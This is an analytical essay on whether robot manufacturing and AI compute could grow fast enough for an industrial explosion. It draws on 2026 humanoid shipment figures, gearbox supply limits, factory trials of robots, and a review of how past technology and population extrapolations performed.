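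Humanoid shipments in 2026 have stayed near the trend. Counterpoint Research counted over 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the year so far, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, which is 3.4 times Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025 and implies a doubling time of about seven months. But most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, and industrial orders are still small. For example, the logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

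To make a million humanoids a month by the end of 2028, manufacturers would have to raise production almost 190-fold in under two and a half years, doubling it every 3.8 months. The target is easier to reach if it includes self-driving vehicles and assembly-line machines, as it does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

### What a wartime effort could add

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand for them would be almost unlimited. Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand to see how much faster robot production might grow in response.

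| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during the surge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1x | 4.65x | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1x | 1.7x | 1.7 |

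Denain and Rivière concluded that a surge multiplies yearly growth by roughly 1.4 to 2.2, excluding the cases of rubber and drones. Quadruped production now grows about 2.3x a year, so a surge would raise that to between 3.2x and 5.1x. They estimate that production would then double every 5–8 months for quadrupeds and every 10–16 months for mature types such as arms, drones and wheeled robots. These figures cover only robots, not the mines, power plants and factories that a fully automated economy would also have to double.

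It isn't clear whether wartime production is a good comparison for robot production. A robot that could replace a manual worker would have a far larger market than tanks, so it would attract more money. But wartime governments can order whole industries to switch products, and even then the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry. Ukraine's drone makers faced fewer obstacles because they could start in workshops, and their production passed 2 million drones a year.

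### Factories and gearboxes

A surge can't raise output much until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think 6–9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if cost is not a constraint. Factories there usually take 10–12 months. In most Western countries a new plant takes over two years, though companies can refit an existing car plant in 6–10 months.

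Denain and Rivière based their estimate of floor space on RoboFab, a factory where the American company Agility Robotics hopes to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assumed it would achieve 60% of that, which works out to about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the figure for cars. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet, about as much as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. UBTECH's newer plant in Liuzhou, which opened in September, has about 14,000 square meters and a planned capacity of over 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). That is a similar density, about 0.07 robots per square foot a year.

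The staffing estimate is less certain. Based on battery and car factories, Denain and Rivière expect 40,000 people to build the 20 plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and with the same number of workers per robot, the 20 plants would need almost 800,000. Larger factories should need fewer workers per robot, but perhaps not few enough to match the estimate.

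Most humanoid robot parts are plentiful. Even a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the world's cameras. The main exception is the precision reducer, a gearbox that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The table lists how many humanoids the current supply of each scarce part could support if no other industry used that part.

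| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints that carry weight | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The limit of 500,000 humanoids is only about three doublings above the present rate of production. The limit for quadrupeds is 750,000. More elaborate hands would lower the limit for humanoids. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and a robot like that could need three times as many reducers as the one in Denain and Rivière's calculation.

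Reducers are much easier to make than EUV machines, because they don't need a cleanroom and their tolerances are in micrometers instead of nanometers. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030 under current plans, but think a surge in demand could increase output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year.

Denain and Rivière combined these limits in a scenario in which demand surges at the end of 2027. By then the world would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. The wartime growth rates would raise that to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030. But manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, so they consider 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. For quadrupeds, their central estimate is 8–15 million a year.

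If each humanoid robot did the work of four people, 10 million of them would do the work of 40 million people. That is five times the American construction workforce, enough to build many fabs and power plants, but only about 1% of the world's workers.

### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

Todd's estimate for existing industry is much higher: half of the world's car factories, once converted, could make 500 million robots a year. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so those factories would have to produce about 11 robots in place of each vehicle. Although a car weighs as much as ten or more robots, weight is a poor guide to assembly work because a robot has dozens of motorized joints. Denain and Rivière found that robot and car factories make about the same number of units per square foot, and *AI 2027* also assumes roughly one robot per car. On that basis,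 half of the factories would make about 45 million robots a year.

Todd calls the figure an order-of-magnitude estimate and agrees that robots might take twice as much processing for their weight. Todd also expects that reaching this scale by a conventional path would take up to 20–30 years, while superintelligent AI might reach it in less than five.

Materials become a problem at high production volumes. Todd mentions a suggestion that the batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's present lithium output. At that rate, 45 million robots a year would need a little under half of present output, and 10 million would need a tenth.

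Todd assumes that robots wear out after three years on average, so keeping 900 million at work would take 300 million new ones every year, even with no growth in the total.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots' abilities improved much faster in 2026 than in 2025. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, a type of AI that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container. It succeeded 96% of the time. Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran.

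Results vary widely between tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports large gains over an earlier model on some tasks, with success rates rising from zero to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from zero to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Fingers are a particular weakness. In July, the previous version screwed in a light bulb with five-fingered hands only 36% of the time, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. With simple grippers, it succeeded in 74–90% of attempts at picking up objects, sorting tools and inserting parts. If grippers are good enough for most factory work, manufacturers can also save on reducers.

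General-purpose language models can now also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models that operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints by writing and running code. Each model practiced ten tasks five times each, kept its notes and code, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and it correctly fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor every time. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

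Tests on real robots show the same rapid improvement from a lower starting point. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 two-armed tasks, running each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

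Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index. For two years, the best model's odds of outscoring a 2024 model on the same test doubled about every five months. Since September, they have doubled about every five weeks. These odds measure relative skill, so their doubling time can't be compared with those of robots or compute. The five-week figure also rests on only a few recent releases. Playground sells robot evaluations.

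On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's data, the best language model finishes only one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation, or $230 an hour. In Binder's model, the server costs about $3,300 for each worker it replaces. At $230 an hour, that would pay for about 14 hours of work. Playground projects that if the pace since September continues, the best model could finish nine in ten of these tasks in a year, at $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter.

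### What a 96% success rate means in a factory

Suppose a robot has to install a pump in 100 steps, and any failed step ruins the job. If it succeeds at each step 96% of the time and the errors are independent, it finishes the job with probability 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%. It would need to succeed at 99.3% of steps to finish half of its jobs, and at 99.9% to finish nine in ten.

The result changes a lot if the robot can notice a failure and try again. The last column of the table shows the result with one retry at each step, which has the same chance of success as the first try.

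| Success at each step | 100-step jobs finished without retries | With one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 37% |
| 96% | 1.7% | 85% |
| 98% | 13% | 96% |
| 99% | 37% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99.99% |

A robot can pick up a bracket it drops, but it can't undo the damage if it cracks an EUV mirror or fits the wrong seal in a vacuum chamber, and it may not notice the mistake. Retries also fail more often than the table assumes when the cause of the first failure, such as a bent part, is still there. So a robot with a 96% success rate might already be useful for sorting parts but not for much of the work inside a fab.

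The 61% in Artificial Analysis' test doesn't belong in the first column, because each episode consists of many movements. The 96% at Mercedes-Benz might belong there if it refers to single brackets.

### Working a whole shift

The best evidence on longer operation comes from humanoid robots in Xiaomi's car factory. Over four months, the robot's success rate at loading nuts rose from 90.2% to 98%, one percentage point below human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). In July, its success rate at sorting side panels for the center console was 90%. By November, a robot had worked an eight-hour shift at that station, corrected its own errors and met the day's production target, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026).

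These are Xiaomi's own figures, and outside observers have questioned them. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) says two robots covered the shift and reports doubts about how much of the video shows real autonomy. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, notes that the 98% applies to one task and that people still have to step in.

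Parolari gives the robots' working cycle as 76 seconds, or about 380 cycles in a shift. A robot with a 98% success rate would fail about eight times per shift and one with a 90% rate about 38 times, compared with about four for a person. If each failure takes someone two minutes to fix, one attendant could look after about 30 robots at 98% but only six at 90%. Thirty robots per attendant would save most of the labor at such a station, but output would still depend on the number of attendants, which a self-copying industry can't double every year.

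Robots did worse in a less controlled test in November, when six of AgiBot's robots ran a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours (TechSpot, *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store*, 2026). They completed 1,730 tasks, but 683 were greetings. Excluding greetings, each robot averaged about seven tasks an hour. Two of the six failed the assessment, including a cleaning robot that came across a full trash can and wandered out of the store. In its account, AgiBot doesn't say whether the robots stopped to charge or had human help.

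TechSpot also cites a January report that humanoids worked about half as fast as people. At that speed, a robot working around the clock would replace two workers instead of Binder's four, and the industry would need twice as many robots.

Machines designed for one job already run reliably at commercial scale. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). An automated industry could use many such specialized machines and humanoids only for the rest, though engineers or AI would have to design and test a machine for each job.

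### Would automated AI research bring capable robots?

Recent results give some support to the Plan A author's view that automated AI research and capable robots will arrive close together. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how a general-purpose model used a cheap robot arm and some brushes to learn to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture in five attempts. Among 21 language models in Playground's index, those better at coding are usually also better at controlling robots (rank correlation 0.81).

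But coding ability doesn't fully explain the latest models' lead. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points above what its coding results predict, which multiplies its odds of winning a comparison by about nine. Playground suggests that AI laboratories have started training their models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. If so, progress in AI research doesn't automatically improve robot skill, but a laboratory that works on it can make large gains within months.

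One commenter on Plan A, who has spent a lot of time in industrial plants, was more skeptical. The commenter argued that researchers tend to dismiss "basic" problems that turn out to be very hard, such as folding sheet metal, and that many ordinary factory tasks need a specialist. Even with capable robots, the commenter expected permits, raw materials and logistics to delay self-building factories by years. A large industrial robotics company founded today might not mature until 2040.

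The date is the weakest part of this argument. The commenter based it on how long companies such as SpaceX took to go public, but SpaceX was launching rockets long before then. The T-shirt result also shows that a task can go from impossible to possible in two months. The objection about variety is stronger. A test with 16 tasks covers a tiny part of the work in a mine or a fab, and the hardest remaining tasks determine how many people the site still needs.

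Permits and logistics would cause delays no matter how clever the robots were. South Korea, for example, had to grant an exemption from its safety-barrier rules before 20 humanoids could share factory floors with people, TechSpot reports. Governments could waive such rules, as they do in *AI 2027*, but better AI doesn't guarantee that they will.

If robots become capable later than the forecasts assume, the overall delay might be shorter than it seems, at least at first. Todd doubts that robot workers would speed up the construction of robot factories much in the early years, because plenty of people are available to build them. Companies could therefore expand production while the software was still improving, if investors were willing to pay for factories before the robots had been shown to work.

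## How have past extrapolations of this kind performed?

Forecasters have extrapolated computing trends since the 1960s. Constant exponential trends have often held for decades, though usually at a slower rate than the one first measured. Forecasts that growth would keep accelerating have done much worse, although few were specific enough to score. Experts and official bodies have also repeatedly made forecasts that were too low, most clearly for solar power and recent AI. Because none of this history includes an economy run by robots, it is a better guide to how long today's trend might last than to whether robots would change it.

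### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling about every year. He had only a few years of data, ending at around 60 components, and predicted that a chip would have 65,000 by 1975. The industry came close, and Moore later counted nine doublings in those ten years instead of ten.

In 1975 Moore predicted that the doubling time for components per chip would lengthen from one year to two by about 1980. Past growth had come from larger chips, finer features and layouts that wasted less space, and he expected it to slow because designers had little wasted space left to remove. This second forecast held for half a century. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022, which is one doubling every 2.04 years. If yearly doubling had continued after 1975, a chip in 2022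 would have had over 100 million times as many components as the H100.

Moore correctly forecast a change of trend by splitting growth into factors and finding one that was about to run out. AI's share of the world's advanced wafers is also a factor that can run out, and the forecasts without robots use the same reasoning. This method works better for slowdowns than for speed-ups, because one exhausted factor is enough to slow growth, but a lasting speed-up requires every slow step to get faster.

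The two-year trend also took more and more work to maintain. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The trend stayed steady because the research budget grew fast, so extrapolating it meant assuming that the budget would keep growing.

### Training compute after 2018

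OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year, for a total increase of 300,000-fold. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend might continue, partly because new companies were designing AI chips. Several readers pointed out at the time that compute per dollar was improving far more slowly, so most of the growth had to come from larger budgets.

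*Transformative AI and Compute* repeated the measurement with 57 models and data up to mid-2021. It found a doubling time of 3.6 months over the original period, almost the same as the first result, and 6.2 months over the longer period from 2012 to 2021. Of the 28 models added since the first study, only three used more compute than the earlier record holder, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. The original measurement was therefore accurate, but the trend slowed almost as soon as OpenAI published it.

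Training AlphaGo Zero took roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from then on, the largest training run in mid-2025 would have taken about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of around 70,000. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training run doubled only about every eight months.

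Estimates of compute growth depend heavily on which models and dates are included. AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute for its time, so growth looks faster before it and slower after it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives growth of 4.1x a year across notable models since 2010, a doubling time of just under six months. That longer average has been far more stable than the 3.4-month figure, which covered the years when developers were first moving from a few graphics cards to large clusters. The widely quoted seven-month doubling time for AI chips also includes data from a similar surge, the rush for H100s in 2023.

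### The biological-anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford the compute for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used biological anchors, which are estimates of the compute needed that are based on the human brain, a human lifetime of learning, or evolution, and also forecast prices and budgets. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that the most expensive training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest run would then double every two years.

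The forecast's budget and compute price for 2025 imply a largest training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25% more, which is close for a forecast made five years earlier.

Part of this accuracy was luck, because Cotra probably overestimated both the price of compute and the training budget, and the two errors offset each other. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour and achieves 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. At that price, Grok 4's training would have cost around $700 million.

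The assumed price trend has also held up. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, a dollar buys 32% more each year, and Epoch AI puts the historical improvement at about 30% a year. Since 2023 it has been 49%. Cotra had described the hardware price estimates as the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken".

Cotra's inputs imply that the largest training run grows only 1.9x a year after 2025, reaching about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. Epoch AI knows of no run larger than Grok 4's, but developers now disclose so little that this part of the forecast is hard to score.

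Later forecasters had more information but did worse on spending. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 89 experts answered questions that overlapped with Cotra's inputs. Hadshar, working with the institute, put their answers into Cotra's model. The superforecasters' inputs gave a 35% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2070 and a 60% chance by 2100, while Cotra's own inputs gave about 46% by 2050.

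The forecasts differed most on how quickly prices would fall and budgets would grow. The superforecasters expected the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 to use tens of millions of dollars' worth of compute. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Hadshar found it striking that some tournament forecasts were already wrong by 2023, even though the forecasters made them after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date. Most participants probably treated the recent growth in budgets as a temporary surge, whereas Cotra asked what companies would be willing to pay.

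### The AI 2027 compute forecast after 18 months

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* is recent, but it can already be compared with measured sales. Dean and Epoch AI define H100-equivalents slightly differently, but for most chips the two definitions give nearly the same number. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, while Dean counts them when they are available, which may be a few months later.

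Dean put the stock at 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. Epoch AI's later sales estimates add up to 9.6 million at that date, so the two series start from almost the same level. That total reached 16.5 million by September 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity then grew 2.6x in a year, which would bring the total to about 43 million by September 2026.

Dean expected 40 million at the end of 2026, which implies about 33 million in September if growth was steady. The actual stock was roughly 30% larger. Over these 18 months compute doubled about every 8.3 months, versus the 10.5 months Dean's figures imply. If the stock keeps growing 2.6x a year, it will reach Dean's 100 million in about August 2027, four months earlier than forecast.

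An error of 30% is smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates for many individual chips. But the much simpler method of extending an older trend would have been about as accurate. Epoch AI measured growth of 2.3x a year since 2019 for Nvidia's chips, and applying that rate to Dean's 10 million gives 35 million. Dean's detailed study of packaging and memory suppliers therefore added little accuracy over this period, although, unlike a trend line, it also identified what would probably slow growth later.

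The forecasts for individual companies were less accurate than the forecast for the total. The table compares them with Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Dean's company figures combine each company's starting level with its forecast growth.

| Compute at the end of 2025 | Dean's forecast (million H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI's estimate (million) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 18 | 20 sold, of which 12–16 were running |
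| Google | 4.0 | 5 |
| Meta | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI, including rented chips | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| xAI | 1.5 | 0.6–0.7 |

Dean expected xAI to have more than twice as much compute as it did, but Google bought more than expected, and the errors partly cancelled. Chipmakers can sell to another customer if one buys less than expected, so the world total is easier to predict than any company's share. The errors wouldn't cancel if a shortage or a loss of confidence affected every buyer at once.

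### A population singularity due in November 2026

The best-known forecast of accelerating growth came due on 13 November 2026. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. They found that the population N in year t closely followed a hyperbola:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The typical error was only 7%. The formula gives an infinite population late in 2026, with a stated uncertainty of 5.5 years. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. But the explanation for the curve was serious: people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might develop better technology and grow faster, instead of slowing down as it ran short of food.

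For decades the forecast seemed too cautious. Umpleby, a systems scientist at George Washington University, lists two follow-ups in the journal *Science*, *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). The table compares the formula with the actual population.

| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
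| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

Researchers disagree about when world population diverged from the hyperbolic curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence was evident by the late 1970s. But Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the curve in 1994, and Yakovenko finds that a slightly different hyperbola fits until 2000.

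Most of the disagreement disappears if growth rates and levels are considered separately. To stay on the curve, population had to grow by 0.99 ÷ (2026.87 − t) a year in year t, which is 1.6% in 1965, 1.9% in 1975 and 2.4% in 1985. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.9% in 1975 and 1.8% in 1985. Growth dropped below the required rate in the mid-1970s, but the population was ahead of the curve by then and took another 20 years to fall behind it. Doubling time is likewise a better check than total compute on whether compute is following an accelerating forecast, because the total can stay on schedule long after the acceleration has ended.

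Population stopped following the curve because families chose to have fewer children as they grew richer, not because food or land ran out. Women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and have a little over two today. For most of history, better technology had fed more people, and more people had produced more ideas. That feedback loop ended when extra output no longer produced extra people.

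This failure is not direct evidence against an industrial explosion, because factories could turn output into more robot workers whether or not people want larger families. But von Foerster and colleagues had two thousand years of data and a plausible mechanism, and the loop still broke at a step their equation left out. The equations for robots also leave out human choices, such as how much land governments will open to factories and how much output people will want to consume.

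The data also fit the hyperbola less closely than they first seemed to. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Elizabeth I to within 110. Yakovenko, using modern estimates, finds that until about 1700 population followed a slower curve, which would reach its singularity in 3130. Around 1700, growth became about four times as fast, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Continuing the older curve would give a population of 0.8 billion today, a tenth of the actual number. This one series therefore contains a large speed-up and a large slowdown, and extrapolating the curve that preceded each change would have missed it.

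Even the singularity date is hard to determine from the data. Yakovenko describes a study in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population up to 2000 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, with only modest changes to the exponent. A hyperbolic forecast for robots has the same problem, since a small change in the learning rate moves the date of monthly doubling by years.

Yakovenko now predicts that the world population will peak at 8.2 billion in 2030. The United Nations, which projects births and deaths separately, expects it to grow until the 2080s and exceed 10 billion. Adding a peak to a curve keeps it from rising to infinity, but the date of the peak still depends on the shape the forecaster chose.

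### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

In the 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that computation per dollar had doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by its end. Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and projected from this trend that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2023.

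Computing hardware fell far short of Kurzweil's forecast. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, costs about $43,000 and performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. That is 1.2 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, about 170 times less than Kurzweil expected by 2023. Nvidia's high profit margins explain only a small part of the difference. Over the long run, the performance per dollar of AI chips has taken closer to two and a half years than to one to double.

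Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks much better now than it did to most experts at the time, even though it relied on a compute forecast that failed. Developers made up the difference by spending far more on each system. This is a reason to score the parts of a forecast separately, since a scenario might be right about what AI can do by 2035 but wrong about how fast the world makes chips.

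### A factory on the Moon

In 1980 NASA asked a group of engineers and scientists to study advanced automation in space. One team designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" of robots and machinery would land, spread out solar panels, dig up lunar soil and build a second factory in one year. The factories could then keep doubling or switch to making other products. The team expected the factory to make most of its own parts but to need some of the hardest ones, such as electronics, from Earth.

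NASA never funded the program, and nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials. The closest popular attempt, the RepRap 3D printer of 2008, could print many of its own plastic parts but needed people to assemble it and supply its motors and circuits.

Nobody tested the NASA team's design target of a one-year replication time, so the fact that it hasn't been achieved doesn't show that it was wrong. The estimates by Davidson and Hadshar and by Binder also come to roughly a year, and they use economic data that the NASA team lacked. However, this agreement is weak confirmation, because none of these groups has observed a factory copying itself. The history is more useful as a warning about dates, because the designers thought the necessary robots were within reach, and 46 years later engineers are still working on machines that can sort parts through a whole shift.

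An industry that copies 95% of itself and imports the rest can double only as fast as its suppliers can double the imports. In the NASA design, the imports were computer chips, which are still among the hardest products for an automated economy to make.

### Forecasters who expected too little

The International Energy Agency's solar power forecasts are the most famous ones that were too low. In 2009, when the world had 23 GW of solar capacity, the agency's main scenario had 244 GW in 2030, which implied a doubling time of about six years. The world passed 244 GW in 2016. By the end of 2024 it had about 2,000 GW, after doubling roughly every two and a third years.

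The agency describes its scenarios as showing what would happen under given policies, not as predictions, and governments did adopt stronger policies. But it repeated the error year after year. Each edition started from the latest installations and assumed that companies would keep adding solar panels at about the same rate, so the projected total grew in a nearly straight line. In fact, annual additions kept growing. A compute forecast would fail in the same way if each new edition assumed that AI spending would level off the following year.

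Cost forecasts were just as poor. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Extrapolating the existing cost trend would have been more accurate than nearly all of these detailed models.

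Solar power is an encouraging but limited precedent for fast growth in manufacturing. Panels are small, identical and easy to mass-produce, and they had strong government support, yet their total capacity has taken more than twice as long to double as the robot economy does in *AI 2027*.

Recent AI forecasts have mostly been too low as well. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics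 benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

These results are evidence against dismissing fast forecasts simply because they sound extreme. But most of the surprises were in software and sales. Companies can copy a better model to every data center within hours, and new customers can start paying the same day. The compute behind those models exceeded Dean's forecast by about 30%, a far smaller surprise than the one on FrontierMath.

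Forecasters have also erred in the other direction, by expecting too much too soon from machines that work in the physical world. In 2016 Ford promised to have fully driverless cars carrying passengers in 2021. Argo AI, the self-driving company it had backed, shut down in 2022. The cars could drive well in most conditions long before they could handle rare ones, and robots in factories face the same problem.

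### How quickly errors grow

People remember striking successes and failures, so individual examples may be unrepresentative. Statistical studies avoid some of this bias by testing the same method on many technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested several forecasting formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. For each past year, it fitted the formulas to the data available by then and compared their forecasts with what happened next.

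Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by a generalized version of Moore's law in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Errors grew at an increasing rate as forecasts looked further ahead. When errors were measured on a logarithmic scale, their square root typically rose by 0.025 for each additional year.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, derived a formula for the size of these errors. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved at a statistically significant rate. They then treated each one as a steady trend with random surprises every year. If K is the typical size of a yearly surprise in the logarithm of cost, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead, then

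variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m).

The first term comes from future surprises, and the second from not knowing the true trend. Surprises that carry over from one year to the next make errors larger. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the actual errors across the 53 technologies followed the pattern quite well.

The formula is for costs, but the same reasoning applies to any quantity that grows along a noisy exponential trend. Epoch AI's sales table shows about 0.28 million H100-equivalents added in 2022, 1.3 million in 2023, 5.3 million in 2024 and 14 million in 2025. If Epoch AI's latest growth rate of 2.5x holds for 2026, the four yearly growth factors are 4.6, 4.1, 2.6 and 2.5. Their logarithms vary by about 0.3, so K = 0.3 and m = 4.

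| Years ahead | Share of variance from not knowing the trend | Typical error in yearly additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Factor of 1.4 |
| 3 | 43% | Factor of 2.0 |
| 5 | 56% | Factor of 2.7 |
| 10 | 71% | Factor of 5.9 |

About one forecast in three would miss by more than the typical error. If AI compute starts out growing 2.5x a year, its average doubling time over the next ten years would have about a two-thirds chance of falling between 8 and 11 months, and a 95% chance of falling between 6.5 and 15 months.

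This range is too narrow. Four data points are too few to measure volatility well, and the growth factor fell every year instead of varying at random. Some of the apparent growth in 2024 also came from adding more companies to the data. With 20 years of data and the same volatility, the typical ten-year error would be a factor of 3.2, but AI chips have no comparable record that long.

If additions of compute kept growing 2.5x a year, they would be about 9,500 times larger after ten years. Even if computation per watt kept improving 1.3x a year, AI data centers would need over 20,000 GW at the beginning of 2036, more than the world's present energy use. Compute could therefore follow the present trend for a decade only if industry grew at an extraordinary rate, so extrapolating that trend is not a cautious alternative to forecasting an industrial explosion.

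The forecasts without robots imply an average doubling time of about a year and a half over the decade, just outside the 95% range. Doubling every month or every week is much further outside it. The formula can't rule out any of these rates, because it assumes that whatever produced past growth will continue. People who expect power shortages and people who expect robots both think something will change, and the frequency of past surprises is poor evidence about whether they are right.

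### Does experience or time make things cheaper?

The statistical studies don't settle whether costs follow Wright's law, falling by a fixed percentage with each doubling of production, or Moore's law, falling by a fixed percentage each year. The answer matters greatly for robots. Production of most technologies grows exponentially, which means it doubles at regular intervals, so the two laws give almost the same forecast. This is why Nagy and colleagues found so little difference between them.

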